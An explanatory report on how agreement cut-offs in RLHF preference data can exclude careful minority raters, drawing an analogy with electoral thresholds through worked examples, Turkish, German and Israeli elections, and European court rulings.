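# Electoral Thresholds and the Filtering of Minority Raters from Preference Data

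## What are preference data, and why are disagreeing raters removed?

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person judged better, or of how that person scored each response. Companies that build chat assistants use these records to train the assistants to give answers people want. The people who make the judgments are raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers. Most are paid, often through specialist data vendors.

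Raters disagree a good deal. Developers and dataset builders often respond with an agreement cut-off, which removes a rater, a single rating or a whole item when agreement with other raters falls below a set level. The cut-off is meant to remove careless work, but it can also remove someone who read the item carefully and reached a view that few others in the pool hold.

### From ratings to a finished system

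The main use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect preference data and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

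A rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks which is better, usually on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no tie, so the rater must choose. Before training, developers commonly reduce the answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, which discards much of this detail. Both responses may contain mistakes, and the labels record only which one this rater thought was better.

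When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step, with majority rule as one option. Under majority rule, the answer most raters gave, called the majority label, becomes the item's single answer. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) observes that major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or keep one consensus label.

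The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives one number, r, for a whole response. It rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. When A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the correction is larger in the second case.

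Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. If developers keep all ten records, the best-fitting score difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance of preferring A. If they keep only the majority label, no remaining record favors B, so training keeps increasing the score difference. Real reward models fit thousands of pairs at once and reproduce such splits poorly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual rating.

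In the final step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Raters' judgments affect the finished assistant only through these scores, so if developers discarded a rater's records earlier, that rater has no influence on it. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but they depend on the same records.

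AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the mix of human and AI feedback in the newest systems is not public.

### Two measures of agreement

Ana and Ben each compare ten pairs of responses and write down which response is better:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
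|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Ben | A | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | B | B |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Ana and Ben match on seven pairs out of ten, so their raw agreement is 70%.

Some of that agreement would arise even if neither had read a word. Ana chose A six times in ten and Ben seven times in ten. Two people who picked at random with those frequencies would both say A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and both say B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, which makes 54% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts this amount and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

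κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If Ana had chosen A eight times and Ben nine times, and they had still matched on seven pairs, chance agreement would be 74% and kappa would fall to −0.15. A fixed kappa cut-off is therefore harder to meet on data in which one answer dominates, such as safety labels for responses that are nearly all harmless. On one popular scale, values between 0.21 and 0.40 are "fair" and those between 0.61 and 0.80 are "substantial", but its inventors based these grades on their own opinion.

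Agreement scores for preference data tend to be near the bottom of that range. Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. A version of kappa that gives more weight to large differences was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

### Why developers distrust disagreement

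A cut-off is easiest to justify for items that have one right answer. Suppose that most raters get 85% of two-option items right and that their mistakes are independent. Two such raters will agree on about 75% of items (0.85² + 0.15²), while a person who clicks at random will agree with either of them on 50%. Over enough items the gap becomes clear, so agreement can be used to test the quality of raters without first working out the right answers.

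Common practice follows that reasoning. According to Khuda Bukhsh (2025), the conventional way to find poor raters is to look for outliers, treating distance from the aggregate opinion as a sign of bad work. In *The Consensus Trap*, a critical review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) likewise describe a field that picks raters by past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others.

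The worry behind removing disagreeing raters is well founded. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, collect evidence that some raters tire, settle for the first passable answer, or choose labels to maximize their pay. Others misread the task. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which deals with preferences gathered from ordinary users, describes how a lax filter lets inattentive users contaminate the data, while a strict one leaves too little to train on.

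Rushing also makes ratings less accurate. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a panel of junior raters judged research pitches. When the researchers dropped those who had spent less than a minute per pitch on average, mean accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.7%. That difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.066). Because raters were filtered by time spent, the result supports removing hurried raters more than it supports removing disagreeing ones.

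Inconsistency is also too common to come only from a few bad raters. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. If random slips on two-option items explain that figure, two people with identical views and the same rate of slips would also disagree on about 25% of the items, and a cut-off at 80% raw agreement would tend to remove them both. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in PRISM, a large preference dataset. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 54% of some 60,000 comparisons, and by at least twice the rater's own standard deviation in 21%.

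### What a low agreement score can mean

Carelessness is one cause of a low score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes this kind of label noise from preference ambiguity, where several responses are valid for different users. When judging a cut-off, it helps to divide preference ambiguity further, because a rater can disagree with the others after interpreting the instructions differently, or because they have different values or know more.

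Instructions can often be read in more than one way. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early RLHF system from OpenAI, whose raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of those words, and Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement common in the field. Prompts can be ambiguous too. One HelpSteer2 user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Zhang and colleagues found underspecified tasks like this in about a fifth of the disagreements they sampled.

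Ratings also depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same RLHF data rated several times to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the task formulation. Xu and Jurgens cite this work to support the claim that scores and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgments.

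Values and tastes account for much of the rest. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Length alone figured in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The researchers identified these causes by reading the examples, several causes can apply to one example, and the three researchers who cross-checked them agreed with a kappa of only about 0.6. The figures are good evidence that error is not the main cause of disagreement, but weaker evidence of how large each cause is.

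HateXplain, a dataset in which raters label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlight the words that led them to the label, allows a more direct check of whether inattention causes disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and offensive. Raters who chose different labels highlighted words that overlapped as much as those of raters who chose the same label (0.59 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), whereas inattention should have led them to highlight different words. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed. The raters had noticed the same evidence but differed on what counts as hateful. With three raters per post and no information on their backgrounds, the data do not show whether culture or individual temperament explains the difference. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human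 Feedback* (2026) reports that even specialists judging AI answers on mental health disagreed, because they held different clinical philosophies.

Raters can get the same low score because they know more than the others. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language that insults a minority, which most raters may miss but members of the targeted group recognize. Factual errors can have the same effect, since a rater who spots one that the others missed will disagree with them. Zhang and colleagues found a fabrication or other fault in a response in 14% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and they note that raters can find such faults hard to detect.

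Two more raters, Carla and Dov, show why the score does not separate these cases. Carla tosses a coin for every pair. Dov reads everything carefully, agrees with Ana on pairs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and disagrees on the other five. Those five are contested items, meaning that groups of raters disagree on them because of differences in outlook and not only because of mistakes.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
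|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Carla | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Dov | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | A | A |

Carla and Dov each match Ana on five of the ten pairs. Each chose A five times, so chance agreement with Ana is 50% and kappa is zero. Any cut-off that removes Carla for disagreeing with Ana also removes Dov. It takes more information than the score to tell that Carla is a careless rater while Dov is a dissenting rater, someone who pays attention to the item but reaches a view most others do not share. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve legitimate disagreement, but they concede that distinguishing it from error remains a practical challenge.

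Whether Dov's removal is a loss depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for; they may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks; or they may hold some authority as representatives of the public. Agreement is a sensible check when raters stand in for the designers or report on facts, because their answers should then converge. It is the wrong check when raters represent a population, because a divided population should produce divided ratings. Even on factual questions, though, agreement indicates accuracy only if the majority is right.

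### The comparison with elections

An agreement cut-off may filter opinions in much the same way that an electoral threshold filters parties. In many parliaments, a party receives seats only if it wins a minimum share of the vote set by law. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) models this rule as a minimum number of supporters for every party in parliament. Similarly, a rater whose views are rare in the pool will disagree with most of the others on contested items and may fall below the cut-off. That rater then loses all influence on the reward model, while an equally careful rater with more common views stays in. No published source appears to make this comparison, so it is this report's own argument, but some works relate preference data to voting in other ways. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares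 raters with voters and lists the differences, including that each rater sees only a small part of an endless range of responses. Coyne likens a representative pool of raters to a "mini-legislature", and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies proportional representation, an idea from voting theory, to preference learning.

Unlike a vote for a small party, which is a choice, some ratings have a right answer, for example when raters judge whether a response contains a false statement or a post contains a coded insult. The central question is whether an agreement cut-off that removes careless raters also discards careful minority judgments that are correct.

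## How does an electoral threshold change who is represented?

Electoral thresholds are used in proportional representation, a family of voting systems that give parties seats roughly in line with their votes. In winner-take-all systems such as Britain's, the candidate with the most votes takes the district's only seat and, as Lijphart puts it in *Electoral Systems* (2012), "all other voters remain unrepresented". Proportional systems mostly avoid this, but a legal threshold still leaves some voters unrepresented, because people who vote for a party below the threshold elect nobody.

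### From votes to seats

In a hypothetical parliament with 100 seats and one national district, six parties, A to F, win 38%, 27%, 17%, 9%, 4.9% and 4.1% of the vote. The largest-remainder method divides the total vote by the number of seats to get a quota, here 1% of the vote. Each party receives one seat for every full quota it won, which gives them 38, 27, 17, 9, 4 and 4 seats, or 99 in all. The last seat goes to the party with the most votes left over. E has 0.9% left and F has 0.1%, so E gets the seat and finishes with five.

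If the law gives seats only to parties with at least 5% of the vote, E and F drop out and the seats are divided using the remaining 91%. Each seat now requires 0.91% of the vote, so A's votes entitle it to 41.76 seats, B's to 29.67, C's to 18.68 and D's to 9.89. The whole numbers add up to 97. The three spare seats go to D, A and C, and B's remainder is about a hundredth of a seat too small to get one.

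| Party | Votes | Seats without threshold | Seats with 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 38 | 42 |
| B | 27% | 27 | 29 |
| C | 17% | 17 | 19 |
| D | 9% | 9 | 10 |
| E | 4.9% | 5 | 0 |
| F | 4.1% | 4 | 0 |

Suppose A and D form one political camp and the other four parties form another. Together, A and D won 47% of the vote, which would give them 47 seats and leave them in opposition if there were no threshold. With the threshold, the same votes give them 52 seats, enough to govern.

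The calculation spreads the nine seats that E and F lost over all the surviving parties in proportion to their size, so A gained four, B and C two each, and D one. Five of the nine went to the camp that E and F opposed.

The votes for E and F are wasted votes, meaning votes for parties that win no seat. Once the wasted share is known, it is easy to work out how many votes a majority requires. If w percent of the vote is wasted, a party or coalition needs just over half of what remains:

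votes needed for a majority of seats ≈ (100% − w) / 2

When 9% of votes are wasted, parties need more than 45.5% of the vote to win a majority of seats. A and D together had more than that but less than 50%, so the threshold changed the winner. Rounding can shift the result by a seat or so, and results can differ more from the formula in countries that allocate seats district by district.

Largest remainder is one of several methods for allocating seats. The d'Hondt method divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. The Sainte-Laguë method divides every party's votes by the same number and rounds to the nearest whole seat, with the number chosen so that the results add up to the total number of seats. Gallagher (1991) argued in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems* that no method is simply more proportional than the others,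 because each embodies its own idea of proportionality. The choice makes little difference in the example with the threshold in place, where Sainte-Laguë produces the same seats as largest remainder and d'Hondt moves one seat from C to B. A and D together have 52 seats under all three methods.

### Measuring the distortion

Disproportionality is the gap between parties' vote shares and their seat shares. The usual measure is the Gallagher index, also called the least squares index:

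G = √( ½ × Σ (V − S)² )

V is a party's percentage of the votes, S is its percentage of the seats, and the sum runs over all parties. A score of 0 means that every party's percentage of the seats equals its percentage of the votes.

Without the threshold, only E and F have a gap, of 0.1 points each. The squares add up to 0.02, half of that is 0.01, and the index is the square root, 0.1. With the threshold, the gaps are 4, 2, 2, 1, 4.9 and 4.1 points. Their squares add up to 65.82, half of that is 32.91, and the index is 5.7.

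Trinity College Dublin's *Least squares index*, Gallagher's own page on the measure, says that he devised it in 1989 and that Lijphart later adopted it as his main measure. It also notes that different measures can rank the same results differently. One reason is that squaring makes a few large gaps count for more than many small ones. If the 9% for E and F had gone to nine parties with 1% each, the seats in parliament would be the same and just as many voters would be unrepresented, but the index would be 4.1 instead of 5.7. The index also does not show whether a different side has gained the majority. That depends on which parties lost the votes and who would have governed with them.

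### Thresholds that no law sets

Small parties can fail to win seats even where the law sets no minimum vote share. Most countries divide their seats among districts, and a district with four seats cannot represent ten parties, so its size creates a natural threshold.

The exact level depends on how the other votes fall, so political scientists work with two limits. The threshold of inclusion is the lowest share with which a party can win a seat if everything goes its way. The threshold of exclusion is the highest share with which it can still fail if everything goes against it. For a district of M seats and n competing parties under the d'Hondt method, Taagepera (1998), in *Nationwide Inclusion and Exclusion Thresholds of Representation*, gives these formulas:

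inclusion = 100% / (M + n − 1)

exclusion = 100% / (M + 1)

In a four-seat district with five parties, the limits are 12.5% and 20%. A party with 19.9% of the vote wins no seats if a single rival takes the other 80.1%, because a quarter of the rival's vote is 20.03%. A party can win a seat with a smaller share when its opposition is split. If three parties win 24.9% each and a fourth wins 12.4%, a party with 12.9% takes the last seat, because half of 24.9% is only 12.45%.

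For most purposes a single figure between the two limits is enough. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective threshold in electoral systems* recommends a formula from Lijphart:

effective threshold ≈ 75% / (M + 1)

The formula gives a four-seat district an effective threshold of 15%. A 14-seat district is about as hard on small parties as a legal threshold of 5%. Small districts can therefore keep parties out as well as a formal rule can, as the *Comparative Report on thresholds and other features of electoral systems* explicitly states. In a very large district, the effective threshold is close to zero. Israel elects all 120 members of the Knesset in one national district, which gives an effective threshold of about 0.6%. The legal threshold of 3.25% is five times as high, so the law, not the district size, keeps small parties out.

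The formula applies within a single district, but people often mistakenly apply it to a whole country. If 100 districts elect four members each, a party with 15% of the national vote will almost certainly be stronger than average somewhere and win seats there. Votes concentrated in one place can win a seat when the same number spread across the country would not. In Taagepera's historical data, a party or candidate in Britain won a seat with as little as 0.13% of the national vote between 1922 and 1987. In New Zealand, which also used single-member districts, a party once won 12.3% of the national vote and no seats.

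A national legal threshold removes this advantage. A party that dominates one region but falls below the threshold nationally wins no seats, unless the law makes an exception.

### Turkey in 2002

Turkey combined both obstacles in 2002. It elected 550 members in 85 districts by the d'Hondt method, and parties also needed 10% of the national vote. Only two of 18 parties reached 10%, according to the official results in OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Parliamentary Elections 3 November 2002* (2002), a report by European election observers. The Justice and Development Party (AK) won 34.3% of the vote and 363 seats, or 66%. The Republican People's Party won 19.4% of the vote and 178 seats. Independents, who did not have to meet the national minimum, won the other nine seats. About 45% of the votes went to parties that won no seats.

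The threshold accounts for most of AK's gain. AK had 64% of the votes for the two parties that passed the threshold, so excluding the other parties was enough to take it from about a third of the vote to nearly two thirds of the seats. The d'Hondt method and the districts added a few more points. The Gallagher index for these figures is about 27, nearly five times the value in the six-party example.

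Five of the excluded parties were not small by European standards and would have cleared a 5% threshold: the True Path Party (9.55%), the National Movement Party (8.3%), the Youth Party (7.25%), the Democratic People's Party (DEHAP, 6.2%) and the Motherland Party (5.1%). With the same votes, a 5% threshold would have cut the share of wasted votes from 45% to about 9%. DEHAP's main base was among Kurdish voters. The observers concluded that the actual threshold virtually eliminated the chance of regional or minority parties entering parliament.

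AK won more votes but fewer seats in each of the next three elections than it had in 2002. The Electoral Reform Society's *Crossing the threshold* (2015) lists 46.6% of the vote and 341 seats in 2007, then 49.8% and 327 seats in 2011. Between 2002 and 2011 the party gained more than 15 points and lost 36 seats, as more of the vote against it elected members of parliament. Under a high threshold, the number of seats a party wins depends heavily on how its opponents' votes are divided, which its own supporters cannot control.

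### Germany in 2025

Germany's threshold is half as high, and the distortion in February 2025 was much smaller, but it still determined which coalitions were possible. Germans cast two votes, and the second, for a party list, determines how many seats each party gets. According to the Federal Returning Officer's official results, *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), an economically left-wing and culturally conservative party, won 4.981% of second votes. The liberal Free Democrats (FDP) fell from 11.4% in 2021 to 4.3% and lost all 91 of their seats.

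The Federal Returning Officer's *Korrekturen zum endgültigen Ergebnis im Bundesgebiet* lists the exact counts. Of 49,649,512 valid second votes, BSW won 2,472,947, about 9,500 short of 5%. Parties that won no seats received 6,816,156 votes, or 13.7%, and about two thirds of those votes went to BSW and the FDP. The Gallagher index comes to about 6.5 if the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, count as separate parties.

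With 13.7% of the vote wasted, a coalition needed only about 43.1% of the vote to win a majority of seats. The CDU, the CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) had 44.9% between them. They won 328 of the 630 seats, above the 316 needed for a majority, and formed a government.

Under Germany's Sainte-Laguë method, BSW would have won 34 seats with exactly 5% of the vote. The three governing parties would have had 310, six short of a majority, and would have needed another partner. A shift of one vote in about 5,200 would therefore have changed which parties could form a government.

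### The cliff at the line

In a proportional system without a threshold, a few extra votes usually bring a party nothing and occasionally bring it one more seat. At a legal threshold, they bring it several seats at once. In the six-party example, if one voter in a thousand moves from B to E, E reaches 5.0% and goes from no seats to five. A then has 40 seats, B 28, C 18 and D 9. A and D together fall from 52 seats to 49, and the majority returns to the other camp, which includes B even though B has lost a seat.

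A party gains more seats by crossing a higher threshold. In a parliament of 100 members, a party that just reaches a 5% threshold receives at least five seats, and one that just reaches a 10% threshold receives at least ten. A high threshold therefore excludes larger groups and makes more seats depend on the last few votes.

In the March 2026 state election in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, the SPD cleared the 5% threshold with 5.5% of the vote and stayed in parliament, while the FDP and the Left each won 4.4% and no seats. The SPD had only about a quarter more votes than either party. The FDP had sat in that parliament continuously since 1952. The Statistisches Monatsheft Baden-Württemberg (2026), the state statistical office's journal, reports that all excluded parties together won 15.8% of the vote.

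The September 6 election in Saxony-Anhalt came closer to repeating the six-party example. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which hoped to govern alone, won 43.8% of the vote and 39 of the parliament's 83 seats, according to CBS News, three short of a majority. The CDU, SPD, Greens and Left also won 39 seats between them, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election* (2026). The remaining five went to BSW, which passed the threshold this time with 5.3% of the vote, according to Berlinboxx's *Berliner Stimmen zur Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*.

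About 6.9% of the vote went to parties below the threshold, so a majority of seats required roughly 46.6% of the vote, and the AfD fell almost three points short. If BSW had also missed the threshold, the requirement would have dropped to 43.9%, just above the AfD's 43.8%. The AfD would have had either 41 seats or the 42 needed for a majority, but the published percentages are too rounded to tell which. A few thousand BSW voters may therefore have prevented a far-right government, intentionally or not.

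### How voters and parties adapt

Because voters know about the threshold, some supporters of a party that looks likely to fall short vote for a larger one so that their vote will count. If many do this, the party falls short as predicted. Some supporters of larger parties instead vote for a smaller ally to help it reach the threshold. In the six-party example, B's supporters would benefit from doing this because their camp would gain five seats from E and lose only one from B.

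Both decisions depend on what voters expect. Swedish researchers ask people whether they think each small party will reach the country's 4% threshold, and *Kampen mot fyraprocentspärren* (Fredén, 2026) compares answers from 2022 and 2025. Polls guide these expectations, but a poll's usual margin of error is larger than the gap that kept BSW out of the German parliament.

Voters in Saxony-Anhalt recently rescued a small party. Campaigners urged people to vote tactically for the Greens and the SPD, because if either had dropped out of parliament, the AfD would have needed fewer votes for each seat. Polls up to July had given little sign that the Greens would get in, but they won 8.9%, their best result ever in the state. The Heinrich Böll Foundation attributes this largely to the tactical campaign and reports that the gains came mainly from former CDU voters, along with people who had not voted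 before.

The foundation is close to the Greens, and its figures make the explanation less certain, since three quarters of Green voters named policy as their main reason. Voters still had a reason to vote tactically. If the Greens had ended on 4.9% and the CDU had kept the other four points, the share needed for a majority would have fallen from 46.6% to 44.1%, just above the AfD's result. Rescue votes beyond the 5% threshold also counted toward Green seats.

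Parties adapt by running joint lists, merging or withdrawing. E and F could submit one list, win 9% together and take nine seats, which would restore their camp's majority. Even if some of their voters switched to other parties, the list would still reach 5% if it kept five ninths of them. Some countries make this harder by setting a higher threshold for alliances. Poland, for example, requires 5% from a single party and 8% from a coalition.

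In Israel's 2022 election, two parties opposed to Benjamin Netanyahu, Meretz and Balad, missed the threshold. Haas (2026), in *Over 300,000 votes ‘wasted’ in Israel's election*, reports that more than 417,000 votes went to parties below the threshold that year, which helped Netanyahu's bloc win 64 of the 120 seats. Before the October 2026 election, the opposition consolidated its parties, and Benny Gantz's Blue and White withdrew in the final week. Netanyahu campaigned hard against Amcha Yisrael, a new right-wing party led by a former general, which finished with 1.68%. Votes for parties below the threshold fell by about a quarter, to 306,172, or roughly 5.4% of the total.

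The largest list to miss the threshold was a centrist one that might have joined the opposition, although commentators had expected wasted votes to hurt Netanyahu's side most. It won 154,950 votes, or 2.72%, more than all the failed right-wing parties together. The list was an alliance of two parties, the Reservists and the Economic Party, but it still fell about 30,000 votes short.

An alliance can also fall below the threshold after many years of clearing it. Latvia's Union of Greens and Farmers (ZZS) had been in every parliament since its founding, though its largest member, the Latvian Farmers' Union, had missed the threshold once before, in 1998. Daily Baltic's *ZZS fails to enter parliament for first time* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the alliance had 4.46% with 98% of the votes counted, below the 5% it needed. Two of its leaders partly blamed the result on inconsistency on values,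 a risk for any list that combines parties with different views.

When voters adapt successfully to a threshold, the official figures barely show it. Suppose that everyone who prefers E or F in the example expects those parties to miss the threshold, so E's supporters vote for B and F's vote for C. B then has 31.9% of the vote and C has 21.1%. A, B, C and D win 38, 32, 21 and 9 seats, no votes are wasted, and the Gallagher index returns to 0.1. Yet 9% of the electorate has no representative from the party it prefers. The index compares seats with the votes people cast, so it cannot distinguish a country where small parties win seats from one where their supporters have stopped voting for them.

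## Why do democracies accept thresholds, and how do they limit the damage?

Defenders of thresholds accept that some voters lose their representation. They argue that a parliament split among many small parties works badly, because a government needs a majority to pass laws, and a majority made up of many parties is hard to form and hold together.

They also object to the power that very small parties can gain. In the six-party example without a threshold, B, C, E and F can govern together with 53 of the 100 seats. If F leaves, the other three have only 49. F won just 4.1% of the vote, but its four members can demand major concessions by threatening to bring down the government. With the 5% threshold, A and D govern instead, and D's ten members can make the same threat, so the threshold moves this leverage to a larger party without removing it.

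### Fewer parties, but steadier governments?

Political scientists often measure fragmentation by the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. Four equal parties score 4, while a parliament that one party dominates scores close to 1. The threshold lowers the figure from 3.9 to 3.3 in the six-party example. For Turkey in 2002, the formula gives about 5.4 using vote shares and 1.9 using seat shares.

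In his dissent from a 2014 judgment of Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, Justice Müller pointed out that without a threshold, nine more German parties would have won seats in the European Parliament in 2004, and seven more in 2009. These counts leave out people who avoided small parties because of the threshold, so the true effect could be larger.

The evidence that thresholds stabilize governments is much weaker than the evidence that they reduce the number of parties. Turkey's government tried to show a stabilizing effect before the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008). It counted twenty changes of government in the nineteen years before 1980, when Turkey had no threshold, against three coalition and three single-party governments from 1983 to 2007, when the threshold was 10%. But a military coup and a new constitution also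 separate the two periods. Besides, the elections of 1965 and 1969 produced single-party governments without a threshold, and those of 1991, 1995 and 1999 produced coalitions despite the threshold.

### What the defense does not claim

The main objection to thresholds is that they make votes unequal. German law requires officials to count every vote equally and, under proportional representation, also requires every vote to have the same influence on who sits in parliament. A wasted vote is counted equally but does not have the same influence.

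Thresholds also protect the parties that set them. Members of parliament decide how hard it is for new competitors to win seats. The Federal Constitutional Court warned that on such questions the majority "in a sense acts in its own interests", so it reviews electoral law strictly. Müller doubted that the warning applied to European elections, since members of the national parliament do not hold those seats.

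The usual defense of thresholds does not assume that small parties are wrong. A party with 4% of the vote may have the best pension policy in the country and still get no seats, even if a party with 6% gets in with a ruinous one.

Concern about particular political views has also shaped the case for thresholds. The Irish Times' *German court dismisses EU election hurdle* traces Germany's 5% threshold to the Weimar Republic, where splinter and extremist groups crippled democracy. In the 2014 case, the German government worried in particular about members of the European Parliament who opposed the EU or its bailouts. But a threshold sorts parties by size, and the judges expected parties critical of the EU to win seats with or without one.

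The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted that thresholds favor "sufficiently representative currents of thought". That standard concerns how many people hold a view. The German judges rejected even this argument in 2014, holding that small parties can contribute a good deal to parliamentary debate and that whether a party is representative does not depend on passing a threshold.

The argument that electoral thresholds keep governments stable does not automatically justify other rules that require a minimum of support. A dissenting opinion in a later European Court of Human Rights case made this point about another such rule. Developers who remove disagreeing raters cannot appeal to stable government. They usually claim that the people they exclude are probably careless or wrong, which defenders of electoral thresholds do not need to claim.

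### Turkey's 10% threshold in court

Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak stood for DEHAP in the Turkish province of Şırnak in 2002. Their list won 46% of the province's votes, but DEHAP fell below the national threshold with 6.2%. Two of the province's three seats went to AK, which had 14% of the local vote, and the third went to an independent with under 10%. The two men argued that the threshold violated their right to free elections under the European Convention on Human Rights.

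The European Court of Human Rights gives countries wide freedom to choose their electoral systems. When its judges reviewed Turkey's threshold, they asked whether it had a legitimate aim, was proportionate to that aim, and destroyed the essence of the right to free elections. They accepted that avoiding a badly fragmented parliament was a legitimate aim. On proportionality, they found that Turkey's threshold was the highest in Europe. Only Liechtenstein (8%), Russia and Georgia (both 7%) came close, while a third of the member states used 5% and thirteen used less.

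The judges concluded that a 10% threshold is generally excessive, but ruled for Turkey by 13 votes to 4. They blamed the 2002 result partly on that year's economic and political crisis, and trusted Turkey's constitutional court to prevent extreme rules. They also relied on the ways parties had found to avoid the threshold. In 2007, DEHAP's successor ran its candidates as independents and won 20 seats with about 2% of the national vote. The *Report on the Thresholds and other Features of Electoral Systems* by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, stresses that the ruling rested partly on these safeguards.

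The four dissenters objected that a country should not need "stratagems" to make its elections fair. Independents had to pay a deposit, could not broadcast on television or radio, and did not appear on the ballots that voters living abroad used at the border. Parliament could also close the loophole at any time.

The dissenters also raised an objection that is difficult to answer. The majority excused the threshold because small groups could still get into parliament, but the threshold was meant to keep them out. The majority itself conceded that the strategies these groups used to get in worked against the threshold's purpose. The better the strategies worked, the less the threshold contributed to stability and the more it merely handicapped the parties that had to use them.

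### The 3% recommendation

The court belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organization whose Parliamentary Assembly had already proposed a much lower limit. The Assembly's *State of human rights and democracy in Europe* (2007) recommends that well-established democracies use no threshold above 3% in parliamentary elections. The Assembly wanted parliaments to express as many opinions as possible and still work effectively.

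The recommendation is not binding. The judges in the Turkish case cited it as evidence that 10% was too high, but they did not adopt 3% as a legal limit and described about 5% as closer to common European practice.

### One German court and two parliaments

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court demands stronger reasons than the European court does. It held in *The All Germany Election Case* (1990) that any law that treats parties unequally needs "a pressing ground". In 2011 it struck down Germany's 5% threshold for European elections by five votes to three (The Local, *Court eases entry to European Parliament*, 2011). The German parliament replaced it with a 3% threshold, which the court struck down in 2014, again by five to three.

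The judges would have accepted a threshold if existing conditions or a reliable forecast had shown "some probability" that the European Parliament would function badly without one. Making decisions easier was not a sufficient reason. They rejected even the new, lower threshold of 3%, because a German party could win a European seat with about 1% of the vote, so the rule would still have shut out parties that had earned seats.

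The same court has long allowed a 5% threshold for the Bundestag, Germany's national parliament. The main reason for the difference is that the Bundestag elects a government that depends on its continuing support. The European Parliament has no such government to sustain. Its members form different majorities on different questions, and its two largest groups usually held a majority between them and often cooperated. A party that is tiny in Germany may also belong to a large European party family, so its members can join an existing group rather than fragment the parliament.

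The judges also considered how easily the Bundestag could correct a mistake. If small parties paralyzed the European Parliament, the Bundestag could introduce a new threshold for the next European election. If they paralyzed the Bundestag, it might be unable to pass a law to fix the problem.

Müller replied that a correction would come only at the next election, after the European Parliament had worked badly for the rest of its term. The Parliament already contained more than 160 parties, and almost every other EU country had a legal threshold or an equivalent obstacle. Müller believed Germany could do without a threshold only because other countries had not done the same.

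Neither side could prove what would happen, so the court had to decide who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. The majority placed it on those who wanted to exclude parties. Müller would have let the legislature act on any reasonable forecast.

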